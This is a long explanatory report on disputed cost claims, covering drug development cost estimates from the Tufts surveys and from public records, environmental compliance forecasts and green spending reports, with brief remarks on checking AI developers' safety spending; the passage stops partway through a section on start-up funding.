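# Disputed cost claims in the drug industry, environmental regulation and green spending, and what they teach about checking AI safety spending

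## What a cost claim states and why it may mislead

A cost claim is an organisation's statement of what an activity has cost it or will cost it. Two main kinds appear in public argument. A spending claim is a statement of how much an organisation has spent, or will spend, on a stated purpose, such as researching new medicines or reducing carbon emissions. A compliance cost forecast is an estimate of what obeying a new rule will cost. Drug companies, firms under environmental regulation and companies that report green investments have all made such claims, and outsiders have disputed many of them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar claims about what they spend on the safety of their systems.

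The party that knows a cost best often gains from misstating it. A refinery's engineers know what new equipment would cost and what cheaper options exist, so the official drafting the rule mostly has to ask them. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) note in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that regulated parties generally know more than agencies or campaign groups about how to meet a requirement. But a party's motive to misstate a cost is not evidence that it has done so, and the motive is not always to overstate.

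### Who gains from which figure

Drug manufacturers cite the cost of research to defend their prices. Companies and their trade groups opposed many bills in the US Congress to lower drug prices, arguing that high prices recover research investment, as Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues (2022) recount in *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*. PhRMA (2026), the trade body of the US drug industry, used the same argument in a filing against a proposed federal pricing rule. It cited an estimate that such pricing in the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid would lead to 500 fewer new treatments over ten years.

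The higher the cost of research, the stronger the case against price controls. *Raising the Barriers to Access to Medicines in the Developing World* concludes that the industry has an interest in aggregate figures that include failed projects and the cost of capital, such as the $2.6 billion per drug from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. Companies answer that failed projects and capital are real costs. In *Sustainable rare diseases business and drug access*, Rollet, Lemoine and Dunoyer (2013), of the drug company GSK, point out that a developer pays for years before it earns anything, so any account of its returns should include the value of time.

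Wouters and colleagues found no correlation between estimated research investment and the cost of treatment at launch across 60 drugs approved in the United States between 2009 and 2018. This counts against the claim that a drug's price reflects its own research cost. It does not show whether the research estimates are too high or whether lower overall revenue would mean fewer new drugs.

Firms facing an environmental rule have a different reason to give a high number, because regulators may weaken or drop a rule that looks expensive. IVM and Ecologic's *Literature review on ex-post assessment of costs to business of environmental policies* (2005), which the two European research institutes prepared for the European Commission, summarises a paper by Bailey and colleagues on this incentive. A firm gains from overstating the cost of compliance before a law passes, then works to reduce that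 cost once the law is in force. A forecast can therefore exceed the outcome partly because the firm exaggerated and partly because it later cut its costs, and the gap alone does not show how much is due to each.

Some regulated firms gain from a low cost estimate. Harrington and colleagues cite the economist Evan Kwerel, who argued in 1977 that firms will understate their costs if the regulator charges a fee per unit of pollution, since a regulator who thinks cutting pollution is cheap will set a low fee. Under tradable permits, firms have the opposite incentive, because a regulator who thinks cutting pollution is expensive will hand out more permits. The chemical company Du Pont owned patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the CFC phase-out as a chance to win market share. An article from the Cato Institute, a Washington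 think tank, warned that giving agencies a fixed budget of costs to impose would give them stronger reasons to understate what their rules cost, while firms would still want to overstate it.

Companies may want to report high green spending to win approval from customers, investors or governments. An easy way to raise the figure is to label more of their real spending as green, which critics say Shell did when reporting its spending on renewables. But self-reported environmental spending is not always inflated. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2001), in *The Cost Of Environmental Protection*, compared the environmental spending that US manufacturing plants reported with its effect on their production costs. They found significant overstatement in one industry and no significant deviation in three others. The plants were answering a government survey, so the result may not apply to figures that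 companies publish to improve their reputations.

An AI developer can have the motives of both a regulated firm and a company that reports green spending. It has reason to forecast high compliance costs when it opposes a safety law and to report heavy safety spending when it wants public trust, and it may do both in the same year.

### Basic cost terms

*Ex ante* means before the event, and *ex post* means after it. A ministry's 2025 estimate of what a rule will cost in 2027 is ex ante, while a 2030 count of what firms paid is ex post.

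Out-of-pocket cost is the money actually spent. Capitalised cost adds the return that investors could have earned elsewhere until the product was approved. If a company spends $100 million on clinical trials ten years before approval, and its investors could have earned 8 per cent a year, the out-of-pocket cost is $100 million and the capitalised cost is about $216 million. At 11 per cent, the capitalised cost is about $284 million. The company never spent the difference, but its investors did give up that return. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* reports that the cost of capital made up 33 to 51 per cent of the total in four studies.

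The incremental cost of a measure is what a firm spends beyond what it would have spent without the measure. If a firm needs a new boiler that costs $4 million and a rule requires it to buy a cleaner one for $5 million, the incremental cost of the rule is $1 million.

A joint cost serves two purposes, so any split between them is a convention. For example, an inspector who checks both fire exits and chimney emissions on the same round earns one salary, and nothing about the salary determines how much of it is environmental spending.

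### The five parts of a cost claim

A critic can dispute any of five things in a cost claim: what the claimant counts, what it divides the total by, which period the claim covers, what the claimant would have spent anyway, and whether it has spent the money or only promised it.

Take an invented factory that orders a new chimney filter. The filter catches dust, and it also recovers heat from the exhaust, so the furnace burns less fuel. It costs $10 million to buy and install, and the owner has so far paid a deposit of $2 million. It will run for ten years at $0.5 million a year, save $0.8 million of fuel a year and catch 1,000 tonnes of dust a year. The old filter was worn out, and without the new rule the owner would have bought a plain, less effective one for $4 million, with the same running costs and no fuel savings. Leaving interest aside, all of these figures are true:

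| What the owner reports | Figure |
|---|---|
| Money paid to date | $2 million |
| Purchase and installation | $10 million |
| Purchase, installation and ten years of running costs | $15 million |
| The $15 million per tonne of dust caught | $1,500 |
| Ten-year cost after fuel savings | $7 million |
| Ten-year cost after fuel savings, beyond the cost of the plain filter | minus $2 million |

An owner who opposes the rule would quote $15 million. An owner who wants credit for green investment would quote the same figure, perhaps on the day they pay the deposit. A campaigner for the rule would say it saves the factory $2 million.

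Real disputes over what to count are much like this one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has credited its vehicle standards with better fuel economy and subtracted the fuel savings from their cost. That is legitimate, but it adds another estimate that can be wrong. IVM and Ecologic describe a study of Arizona's vehicle inspection programme in which the EPA's forecast was 15 per cent below the actual cost, mainly because the agency had overestimated the fuel savings.

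Estimates of the cost of developing a drug can differ several-fold depending on what is counted. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, observe that "new drug", "R&D" and "cost" are all ambiguous. For one set of 38 drugs, they estimated a median of $150 million in direct costs, $193 million with the cost of capital, and $708 million with discontinued projects as well. A representative of the drug company Janssen put its spending on the tuberculosis drug bedaquiline at about $500 million, but *Public investments in the clinical development of bedaquiline* notes that the company gave no breakdown. Without one, an outsider cannot tell whether the sum includes discontinued projects or the cost of capital.

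People can correctly call the same cost forecast accurate, too high or too low, depending on whether they compare total cost, cost per plant or cost per unit of emissions removed. Harrington and colleagues imagine a regulator who expects 100 plants to cut their emissions from 100 units a day each to 25, at $200,000 per plant. The forecast total is $20 million, or about $2,667 for each unit of daily emissions removed. In fact, 200 plants cut their emissions from 50 units a day each to 25, at $100,000 per plant. The total is still $20 million, so the forecast total was exactly right. The forecast cost per plant was twice the true cost, but the forecast cost per unit removed was far too low, because the true cost was $4,000.

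The period a cost claim covers is easier to overlook. The factory's filter costs $10.5 million in its first year and $0.5 million in each year after that, before fuel savings. For drugs, Mulcahy and colleagues found that some studies count costs only up to the first regulatory approval, while others include later approvals and trials. The date of an estimate also matters. IVM and Ecologic found that forecasts often use the cost of a prototype for a new technology and leave out the savings from mass production.

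What the firm would have spent anyway is the hardest part to check, because nobody can observe it. Harrington and colleagues explain that an analyst estimating a rule's cost must compare a world with the rule to a world without it. Before the rule takes effect, both worlds are hypothetical. Afterwards, the world without the rule is still hypothetical, so the estimate depends on what the analyst believes would have happened. An ex post figure is therefore better evidence than a forecast, but it cannot simply be read from the accounts. The factory's figure of minus $2 million, for example, depends on the owner's word that it would have bought a $4 million filter.

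For the filter, the simplest of the five questions is whether the money has been spent. $2 million has been, and the rest has not. The answer is less clear for longer commitments. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to give safety research a share of its compute (the computing capacity used to train, test and run AI systems) over the next several years, but the pledge is evidence only of what OpenAI intended to do.

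### False figures, honest errors and different definitions

A cost figure is false in the strong sense when whoever states it knows it is wrong. Harrington and colleagues give the example of Robert Moses, who built much of New York's public infrastructure between the 1920s and the 1960s. According to his biographer Robert Caro, Moses routinely understated project costs to get quick approval, then asked for more money once construction was under way.

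Honest errors can be just as large, and they can lean consistently in one direction. In a study included in IVM and Ecologic's review, executives of British oil companies said their initial estimates for cleaner fuel were on the high side because under-costing a project was too risky. They were describing their own conduct, so their account calls for some caution, but it is plausible because a refiner that budgets too little for a large plant is in serious trouble. Estimates for public projects can be too low without anyone cheating. Suppose a planner picks each component of a project from several options, partly on estimated cost. Even if the estimates are unbiased on average, the planner is more likely to pick options whose costs were underestimated, and the finished project costs more than planned. So a run of forecasts that all miss on the same side is not by itself proof of bad faith.

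An honest error can also become a deliberate one if people keep using an estimate after learning that it is wrong. The French engineers who began a canal across Panama in the 1880s underestimated the task because their experience at Suez misled them. When the true scale became clear, the company's leaders refused to revise the figures because they feared the share price would collapse.

In other disputes both sides' numbers are right but measure different things. Two ex post studies of California's low-emission vehicle standard reached widely different costs, mainly because they treated indirect costs differently, according to Harrington and colleagues. Sometimes what is being measured has changed, as when a legislature adopts a milder rule than the one industry costed. It makes sense to look for different definitions first, because that only requires reading both calculations, whereas showing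 that a claimant lied requires evidence of what the claimant knew at the time, which outsiders rarely have.

### When a dispute counts as settled

A dispute over a cost counts as settled when evidence outside the claimant's control confirms or refutes the claim, on a definition that both sides accept, even if the loser doesn't concede. The evidence must be precise enough to decide the dispute. Harrington and colleagues offer a workable standard for rough data, calling a forecast accurate if the later cost falls within the forecast's own error bounds, or within 25 per cent of the forecast if it is a single figure.

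Evidence narrows a dispute when it rules out part of the range or shows which component the two sides still disagree about. The estimates for the 38 drugs narrow the dispute somewhat, because most of the difference between $150 million and $708 million comes from the allowance for discontinued projects. Anyone who rejects the higher figure therefore knows which assumption to challenge.

A dispute stays open when each side can keep its original figure without contradicting the available evidence. This happens more often than people's confidence suggests. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 environmental experts, some of whom believed that detailed evidence existed on the true cost of particular rules. The researchers could not find that evidence for several of those rules.

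All three situations can arise within a single cost. The supplier's invoice would settle what the factory's filter cost to buy. Maintenance records showing that the old filter was worn out would narrow the argument over incremental cost, since they make a replacement likely but do not show which model the owner would have picked. No record can show how much of the $10 million went on clean air and how much on saving fuel, because it is a joint cost, but the two sides can agree on a rule for splitting it.

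## Confidential company surveys of drug development cost

A drug company's accounts show what it spends each year on research and development (R&D), but not what it spent on each drug. To find the cost of a typical new drug, a researcher needs project records that only the companies hold. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which receives grants from drug companies, gathered figures from those records through confidential surveys. The industry has long quoted the resulting estimates of $231 million per approved drug in a 1991 study, $802 million in 2003 and about $2.6 billion in 2014. Tufts has published the method and the averages but not the companies' answers.

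### How the surveys produce a cost per drug

DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski (2003), in *The price of innovation*, started from a Tufts database of drugs that had entered human testing. They surveyed 24 firms, and ten supplied usable data, covering 68 randomly chosen drugs. The drugs came from the firms' own laboratories and first entered human trials between 1983 and 1994. Twenty-seven had won approval. The rest had failed or were still under test or review, and they mattered because the researchers wanted to count the cost of failure.

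The firms reported what they had spent on each drug in each phase of its trials. Phase I tests safety and dosage, usually in a few healthy volunteers. Phase II looks for early evidence that the drug works in patients, and phase III tries to confirm it in large trials. For each phase, the researchers multiplied the average cost by the share of candidate drugs that get that far:

| Stage | Average cost for drugs that reach it | Share of candidates that reach it | Expected cost per candidate |
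|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | $15.2 million | 100% | $15.2 million |
| Phase II | $23.5 million | 71.0% | $16.7 million |
| Phase III | $86.3 million | 31.4% | $27.1 million |
| Long-term animal tests | $5.2 million | 31.4% | $1.6 million |
| Total | | | $60.6 million |

A company therefore spends an average of $60.6 million testing each candidate. Since 21.5 per cent of candidates win approval, the company must test between four and five, on average, to get one approved drug. Dividing $60.6 million by 0.215 gives $282 million per approval.

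The cost of work done before human trials is harder to assign, because much of that work is not tied to a particular drug. The researchers asked each firm for its total annual spending on work before human testing and on human testing itself, and allowed for a five-year gap between the two. The early work came to 30 per cent of the total, which added $121 million per approved drug and brought the out-of-pocket cost to $403 million. Capitalising that to the date of approval, at 11 per cent a year above inflation, gave $802 million.

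Tufts announced its next study in November 2014. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI, 2014), a campaign group that wants cheaper medicines, reproduced the press release alongside its own criticism. Ten companies had supplied information on 106 drugs that first entered human trials between 1995 and 2007. The out-of-pocket cost per approved drug was $1,395 million and the cost of time was $1,163 million, for a total of $2,558 million. After adjusting for inflation, that was 145 per cent more than in the 2003 study. DiMasi attributed the rise mainly to higher spending on individual drugs and more frequent failures in human trials. The *Journal of Health Economics* published the full paper in 2016, according to Tufts CSDD.

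### The capitalisation calculation

A simplified version of the formula is:

cost per approval = (spending per candidate ÷ success rate) × (1 + annual return)^years

Suppose a company spends an average of $100 million on each candidate and 12 per cent of candidates succeed. The out-of-pocket cost per approval is $100 million ÷ 0.12, or $833 million. If the money is tied up for seven years on average and investors could have earned 10.5 per cent a year elsewhere, the capitalised cost is about $1.68 billion. At 5 per cent, it is about $1.17 billion, which is about $500 million less.

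The success rate matters just as much. If 10 per cent of these candidates succeed instead of 12, the out-of-pocket cost rises from $833 million to $1 billion before any allowance for time.

The Tufts researchers capitalise each phase separately because money spent early is tied up for longer. They use stock market returns to estimate the annual return investors could have expected from an equally risky portfolio. In the 2003 study, an annual return of 9 per cent instead of 11 would have lowered the total from $802 million to $707 million. A drug success rate of 19.5 per cent instead of 21.5 would have raised the total from $802 million to $885 million.

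DiMasi and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which they varied 16 inputs at random within their margins of error. In 95 per cent of the runs, the total fell between $684 million and $936 million. That range allows for an unlucky sample of drugs, but not for false answers from the firms. If every firm had overstated its trial costs by 20 per cent, the estimate for earlier research would also have been 20 per cent too high, because the researchers calculate it from the trial costs. The true total would then be about $668 million, which is below the range.

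### The 1993 review for Congress

Congress had already asked the Office of Technology Assessment, a congressional research agency, to check the earlier Tufts work. The Office's *Pharmaceutical R&D* (1993) examined the 1991 study, which covered 93 drugs from 12 firms, and a 1979 study by Ronald Hansen that used a similar method. The Office converted all the figures to 1990 dollars, which raised the 1991 study's figure from $231 million to $259 million. Out-of-pocket costs made up $127 million of the converted figure.

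The Office decided early on that it could not carry out its own survey. Companies had resisted earlier official demands for their records, and the Office expected that getting data from enough of them would take many years. Instead, it asked whether the firms could have answered accurately, whether they had reason to do so, and whether their answers fitted other evidence.

The Office was fairly satisfied on the first point. Its interviews with company managers indicated that nearly all firms tracked spending by project once a drug reached human trials. Firms might have treated overheads and equipment differently, but the Office doubted that a more careful study would produce a lower figure.

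The Office was more concerned about firms' motives, because a firm that understood the method and its political uses could overstate its costs without anyone finding out. The figure most open to overstatement was the share of spending that came before human trials. Firms in the 1991 study put it at 66 per cent, which the researchers cut to 58 per cent to allow for rising budgets. The Office calculated that if the true share was 53 per cent, the capitalised cost would fall from $259 million to $228 million.

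The most useful test compared the survey with the industry's total spending. The Office assigned the $127 million to each drug that US firms had discovered themselves and got approved between 1979 and 1989, then spread the money over the years of development. The result for 1977 was 5 per cent below the trade association's total for such research. If the firms had reported double their true costs in the survey, the calculation should have produced a figure far above the association's.

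This test has two weaknesses. The association's figures also came from companies, and the Office could not rule out that firms overstated them by the same percentage every year. The test also relied on DiMasi's estimate of how much of the total went on new drugs that firms had discovered themselves. When DiMasi made a similar comparison with different assumptions, he got $155 million per drug instead of $127 million. Because changing the assumptions can move the result by more than 20 per cent, the test will not reliably detect a 20 per cent exaggeration.

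The Office also looked at the staff, animal tests and trials that research required. The number of scientific and professional staff in the industry rose from about 12,000 in 1977 to almost 29,000 in 1989, animal tests became much more expensive, and trials grew larger. These changes were consistent with the rise in cost between the two studies. But larger trials alone could not explain why the average cost of phase III had nearly tripled, so the cost per patient must also have risen sharply. The Office could not verify that it had risen as much as the surveys implied.

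The Office concluded that the out-of-pocket estimates were "reasonably accurate", but it changed how the 1991 study calculated the capitalised cost from them. It thought the study's 9 per cent rate of return was too low for early research, which is riskier than a company's other investments. It used a rate that fell from 14 per cent at the start of a project to 10 per cent at the end, which raised the capitalised cost to $359 million. The Office called this an upper bound. Subtracting the tax that companies save by deducting research costs from their profits, at a rate of 46 per cent, lowered the upper bound to $194 million.

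Both sides could find a figure to quote. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported that the industry's $259 million was $65 million too high. The $65 million is the difference between the original pre-tax figure and the Office's after-tax upper bound, so it is not evidence that firms had inflated their spending. Love (1997), in *Call For More Reliable Costs Data On Clinical Trials*, complained that drug companies preferred the $359 million figure and that the Office had collected little independent data.

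The review had some connection to Tufts, because the Office listed DiMasi among its principal contractors. The advisory panel included executives from Merck and Eli Lilly, but it also had a member from the Consumer Federation of America, and the Harvard economist Frederick Scherer chaired it. The Office took full responsibility for the report, which discussed the firms' motive to exaggerate.

### Secret data and the motive to overstate

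Light and Warburton (2005) wrote the best-known critique of the 2003 study, *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*. They argued that readers could not know what each firm had counted as research, and that some firms had merged or changed their accounting during the 20 years the data covered. They also pointed out that the Tufts centre received unrestricted grants from drug companies, and that the firms in the survey probably knew how the industry would use the result.

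In a reply also titled *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, DiMasi, Hansen and Grabowski (2005) argued that differences in accounting would make the estimate less precise but would not necessarily raise it. They had required firms to report on the survey's terms, whatever accounting systems the firms used. In the original study they had also asked whether research budgets included unrelated corporate overheads, and reduced the figures of the two firms that said yes. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, but the estimate would still be biased if most firms' figures erred in the same direction.

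They replied that firms had little motive to make up numbers, because everyone familiar with the business already knew drug development was expensive. This is less convincing, because in an argument about prices it matters whether a drug costs $400 million or $800 million to develop. Their better point was that the firms knew outsiders would test the results.

One such test compared growth rates. Clinical trials had grown by about 7.5 per cent a year, and medical prices had risen faster than other prices. Together these implied that the cost of trials had risen by 11.4 per cent a year between the 1991 and 2003 studies, close to the 11.8 per cent found in the surveys. But if firms had exaggerated their costs by the same proportion in both surveys, the growth rate would be unchanged, so only a check on the level of costs could detect it. DiMasi and colleagues said they had made such checks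 against total industry spending, and that these also supported the survey.

They also cited estimates from two consultancies, including the Boston Consulting Group's $880 million per drug. The consultants had relied partly on interviews with industry executives, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The 2014 announcement gave critics less information. KEI complained that Tufts had released neither the number of patients in the trials nor the cost per patient. It worked backwards to guess that trials of a successful drug cost $276 million on average. If that guess is right, each dollar spent on these trials becomes $3.50 after allowing for failures, $5.06 after adding earlier research and $9.28 after adding the cost of time. These adjustments are reasonable because failures, laboratory work and delay all cost something, but they also multiply any error in the secret trial costs by about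 nine.

KEI then divided its $276 million by an assumed 5,000 patients and got $55,200 per patient, which it considered too high to believe. Both inputs were guesses, so the result proves nothing about the real data. But Tufts could have replaced the guess about patients without exposing any company by publishing the average number of trial participants for its sample, as the 2003 paper had done for its own (5,303).

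The Union for Affordable Cancer Treatment, a group that campaigns for cheaper cancer drugs, sent DiMasi a list of questions about the study in February 2015. Tufts CSDD posted the letter and his detailed reply, and said it would keep answering questions about its method. Such answers can explain how the researchers made their estimate, but they cannot show that the firms' figures are right.

### Which firms and which drugs

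Fourteen of the 24 firms in the 2003 survey supplied no usable data. Light and Warburton suspected that firms with high costs had been the most willing to take part. DiMasi and colleagues said the firms that declined had cited recent mergers, accounting changes and the work of retrieving old records. The other ten firms accounted for 42 per cent of the industry's research spending, and their mix of drugs by type of disease was almost the same as that of the rest of the industry. This makes a badly skewed sample less likely but still possible, because two firms can work on the same diseases at very different cost.

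The argument over which drugs to include was mostly about definitions. The study covered only new active ingredients that a company had discovered itself. Light and Warburton calculated that these made up about 22 per cent of new drug approvals in the United States, and said they were the most expensive to develop. The rest were drugs bought or licensed from another firm, and new versions or combinations of existing drugs.

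DiMasi and colleagues replied that a new version of an old drug is not a new drug. Of the approvals in 2001–2003 that involved no new active ingredient, 53 per cent were for drugs first approved more than 14.5 years earlier. A company can develop a children's syrup cheaply because someone has already paid to discover the drug and test it as a tablet.

They also corrected Light and Warburton's claim that drugs a company discovers itself cost 3.7 times as much as those it licenses. That ratio came from the 1991 study and left out whatever the original developer had spent before selling the licence.

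The reply is right about the ratio, and averaging the cost of a new medicine with that of a new tablet coating would not be very informative. But the critics had a point about how people use the figure. The $802 million is the average cost of a new active ingredient, so it is the wrong number for a company to cite when defending the price of a reformulated old drug.

Light and Warburton published a second critique in 2011, of a figure of about $1.3 billion. Slate described this figure as the industry's own estimate, which allowed for costs to keep rising. According to a press release from PNHP (2011), a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance, they argued that the estimate assumed larger and longer trials and more failures than independent evidence supported. MaRS's *how much does it costs to develop a new drug* gives their own figure as $59 million or less, plus the cost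 of discovery, which they argued nobody could estimate reliably. Because the $59 million excludes discovery, it is not directly comparable with the Tufts totals, where work before human trials accounts for $335 million of the $802 million.

### Tax relief, subsidies and the cost of time

Light and Warburton wanted the Tufts researchers to subtract tax relief from their cost estimate, citing the Office of Technology Assessment's finding that this relief had cut the net cost of research by nearly half. DiMasi and colleagues answered that they had labelled their figure as a cost before tax, and that a deduction for research is not a subsidy because a tax on profit has to allow for the costs of earning it. Special tax credits are subsidies, but they came to only about 2 per cent of research spending at the large firms whose accounts the researchers examined.

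Whether to use the cost before or after tax depends on what it is compared with. A company that spends $100 million on research and saves $46 million in tax has a cost of $54 million after tax, but it will also pay tax on whatever the drug earns. Comparing the $54 million with revenue before tax makes research look too cheap, and comparing the $100 million with revenue after tax makes it look too expensive.

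The critics also said the estimate ignored public money. DiMasi and colleagues replied that the firms had reported only their own spending, and that government grants had averaged 0.2 per cent of the industry's research budget between 1978 and 2000. KEI objected in 2014 because the study added the same percentage for early research to every drug, even where a government agency had paid for that work. This could badly misstate the cost of a particular drug. It need not distort the average if the percentage comes from the companies' own total spending, as it did in 2003, but again only the companies can confirm that spending.

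Critics scorn the cost of time more than any other part of the estimates, though it also has the clearest defence. DiMasi and colleagues say the consumer group Public Citizen left it out as merely "theoretical", but they thought its existence hardly needed arguing in an economics journal. The Office of Technology Assessment also accepted it, and explained that the capitalised figure, which includes the cost of time, shows how much successful drugs must earn to justify the investment, while the out-of-pocket figure shows how much money companies have to raise.

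The rate is more open to disagreement. An alternative method in the 2003 study used one rate for future research costs and another for future revenue, and its estimates ranged from $696 million to $955 million, depending on the rates.

### What an outsider can check

Anyone can redo the Tufts arithmetic without the confidential data, using a different rate of return or success rate, or leaving out the cost of time. Success rates are also easier to verify than costs, because DiMasi and colleagues drew them from hundreds of drugs and checked the underlying records against commercial databases.

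An outsider can also compare the result with total industry spending, but only roughly. In the 2003 paper, dividing each year's research spending by that year's approvals gave $400 million per drug for 1996 and $1 billion for 2000. This ratio rose much more than costs did, because the number of approvals fluctuates and each year's approvals result from research that companies paid for much earlier.

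Outsiders still cannot see what companies spent on each drug. DiMasi and colleagues offered readers a copy of the questionnaire, which shows what firms were asked to report but not whether they reported it correctly, or whether the firms that declined had lower costs. The 1993 review makes gross exaggeration unlikely for drugs that entered trials in the 1970s, but it did not examine the data behind the $802 million and $2.6 billion estimates. Tufts has published nothing that settles whether firms inflated the costs behind those estimates by 20 per cent or not at all.

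## Estimates of drug cost built from public records

Researchers without access to the Tufts data have estimated the cost of new drugs from other records. Companies listed on US stock markets report their R&D spending to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), online registries list clinical trials, and commercial databases record what investors put into start-ups. Each estimate is a reconstruction, meaning an outside estimate of a company's cost built from records kept for other purposes. Most of the estimates are well below the Tufts figure of $2.6 billion, but much of the difference comes from which drugs the researchers could study and what they counted.

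### Company filings

In 2017, Vinay Prasad and Sham Mailankody used financial filings to estimate the cost of ten cancer drugs from companies with no previously approved drugs. They counted all of each company's R&D spending up to its first approval, including spending on any failed projects. The median was $648 million, according to AJMC's *Bringing Drugs to Market Costs Less Than Previously Thought, Study Finds*. Including a 7 per cent annual return to investors, the median was $780 million in 2018 prices.

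Every company in the sample had succeeded, which makes drugs look cheaper to develop than they are. Suppose five start-ups each spend $300 million on one drug, and only one wins approval. The winner's accounts show a cost of $300 million, but investors in all five have paid $1.5 billion for one approved drug.

*Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) used a larger sample and allowed for failures across the whole industry. The researchers searched SEC filings for the cost of each of the 355 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 2009 and 2018. Many companies reported only a total for all their drugs, and others published no US accounts, so the researchers had usable figures for 63 drugs from 47 companies. They rated only 23 of those estimates as high quality.

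The companies spent a median of $319 million per drug. To allow for failures, the researchers divided the spending in each phase by the chance that a drug entering that phase would win approval. That chance is 13.8 per cent for phase I, so each dollar of phase I spending counted as $7.25. They then capitalised the result at 10.5 per cent a year, which gave a median of $985 million and a mean of $1,336 million.

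Both figures were too low, and in September 2022 the journal, *JAMA*, raised the median to $1,142 million and the mean to $1,559 million. According to its notice, *Error in Data in Study of Estimated Cost of Bringing a Drug* (2022), one of the researchers' sources for success rates had needed correction. The estimated chance of approval for a drug entering phase II fell from 35.1 to 21.0 per cent, so each dollar of phase II spending counted as $4.76 instead of $2.85.

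A careful reader could have spotted the mistake. The original paper also gave phase II success rates of 6.7 per cent for cancer drugs and 27.3 per cent for all other drugs. The combined rate has to lie between those numbers, so it could not have been 35.1 per cent. The correction still took two and a half years to appear, but an outsider would have no chance of finding a similar mistake in the companies' answers to Tufts.

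### Clinical trial records

Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated the cost of developing a drug by adding up the cost of its trials. They used databases covering thousands of clinical trial contracts negotiated by drug companies to estimate that a phase III trial cost an average of $53,180 per patient, including overheads. The average phase III trial had 630 patients, so it cost about $33.5 million. A drug typically needed two or three such trials, which brought its phase III cost to $89.3 million.

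Adding the other stages, including trials that companies run after approval, brought the mean to $172.7 million per drug. Allowing for failures raised this to $515.8 million, and adding a return of 11 per cent a year raised it to $879.3 million. The adjustment for failures can change which drugs look expensive. Spending on a successful cancer drug averaged $84.7 million, about half the overall mean, but so few cancer drugs succeed that the full cost per approval was $1,209 million.

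The contracts also weaken one of the objections to the Tufts survey. KEI had thought its guess of $55,200 per patient was too high to believe, but companies had agreed to pay close to that amount in the contracts.

Sertkaya and colleagues had no direct data on research before human trials, so they used the Tufts ratio of early research costs to clinical costs. Their estimate is therefore only partly independent of Tufts, since early research makes up 40 per cent of their capitalised total, or about $353 million.

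Mulcahy and colleagues instead started from companies' total spending and divided it among drugs. They compared the annual R&D spending of 264 listed companies from 2014 to 2019 with the number of patient-months in each company's trials. A trial that follows 100 patients for a year, for example, has 1,200 patient-months.

The two measures were closely related. In the researchers' main calculation, which gives more weight to companies with more patients, a company with 1 per cent more patient-months spent 0.92 per cent more on R&D. From this they estimated that each additional patient-month was associated with $6,475 of R&D spending. This is much more than the cost of looking after a patient for a month, because companies' R&D totals also include laboratories, overheads and early research.

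The researchers then counted the patient-months in all the trials that ended before approval for each of 38 drugs approved in 2019. At $6,475 per patient-month, a drug whose trials followed 1,000 patients for two years would have a direct cost of about $155 million. They added a return to investors of 8.1 per cent a year and used published failure rates, by disease and phase, to allow for discontinued projects. These two steps raised the median cost per drug from $150 million to $708 million and the mean from $369 million to $1.31 billion.

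The mean cost was $1.18 billion when the researchers assumed a return of 6 per cent, and $1.51 billion when they assumed 11 per cent. The median rose to $1.06 billion and the mean to $1.72 billion when they included trials still running at the drug's approval andYcharged the new drug the full cost of trials that tested several drugs at once or had several sponsors. They left these costs out of their main estimate because they thought including them would inflate it unreasonably.

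A single price per patient-month gives a reasonable average across many drugs but an unreliable estimate for any one of them, because a month in a gene therapy trial is priced the same as a month in a trial of a cheap pill. The method also divides the cost of early research among drugs in proportion to the size of their trials, although a drug that was hard to discover may need only a small trial.

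A larger problem is deciding which R&D spending belongs to new drugs. The companies in the sample spent roughly $130 billion on R&D in 2019. At $1.31 billion each, the 38 drugs come to about $50 billion, and part of that is a return to investors rather than money the companies spent. The FDA approved other products that year, and companies also pay for trials to test new uses for older drugs or support marketing claims. Mulcahy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not cleanly separate these purposes. Attributing all R&D spending to new drugs would give a much higher cost per drug from the same accounts.

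### Mean and median cost

The mean is the total cost divided by the number of drugs, and the median is the cost of the middle drug when they are listed in order of cost. Suppose five drugs cost $100 million, $200 million, $300 million, $400 million and $4 billion. The median is $300 million, but the mean is $1 billion because of the $4 billion drug.

Real drug costs are similarly lopsided. Half of the 38 drugs that Mulcahy and colleagues studied had estimated costs between $247 million and $1.42 billion, but a few cost far more. Excluding two of these lowers the mean from $1.31 billion to $950 million, but lowers the median by less than 10 per cent. These figures imply that the two drugs together cost more than $15 billion, including the cost of failures and capital.

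One of the two was alpelisib, a cancer drug that its developer had tested against many types of cancer at once. There is a case for excluding some of the cost of those trials, because the drug did not need all of them to win its first approval. The other was romosozumab, an osteoporosis drug with unusually large trials. Leaving it out is harder to justify, because large trials are a real cost of developing some drugs.

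The study by Wouters, McKee and Luyten also had an outlier, an estimate of more than $6 billion for Dupixent. BioPharma Dive, a trade news site, suggested that this estimate had probably raised the mean for cancer and immune-system drugs, which was $4.5 billion, compared with a median of $2.8 billion.

The median may better reflect the typical drug, as Mulcahy and colleagues argue, but the mean is more useful for deciding whether the industry's revenue covers its research. If companies earned back the median cost on each of the 38 drugs, they would recover about $27 billion of a total cost of about $50 billion. Critics therefore use the wrong average when they quote the median to argue that drug companies could manage with less revenue, as do companies that quote the mean to defend the price of one ordinary drug.

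### Money raised by start-ups

A start-up with nothing to sell has to pay for its research with investors' money, so the amount it raises gives a rough idea of what it spends. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* (Odouard, Kang and colleagues, 2025) estimates costs this way, using a commercial database of investment deals. Biologics, such as antibodies and gene therapies, are drugs made from living cells or organisms. The researchers began with 91 biologics that the FDA approved between 2017 and 2023 after a faster review reserved for drugs that promise a significant improvement. Only 13 came from start-ups that had kept ownership of the drug throughout its development.

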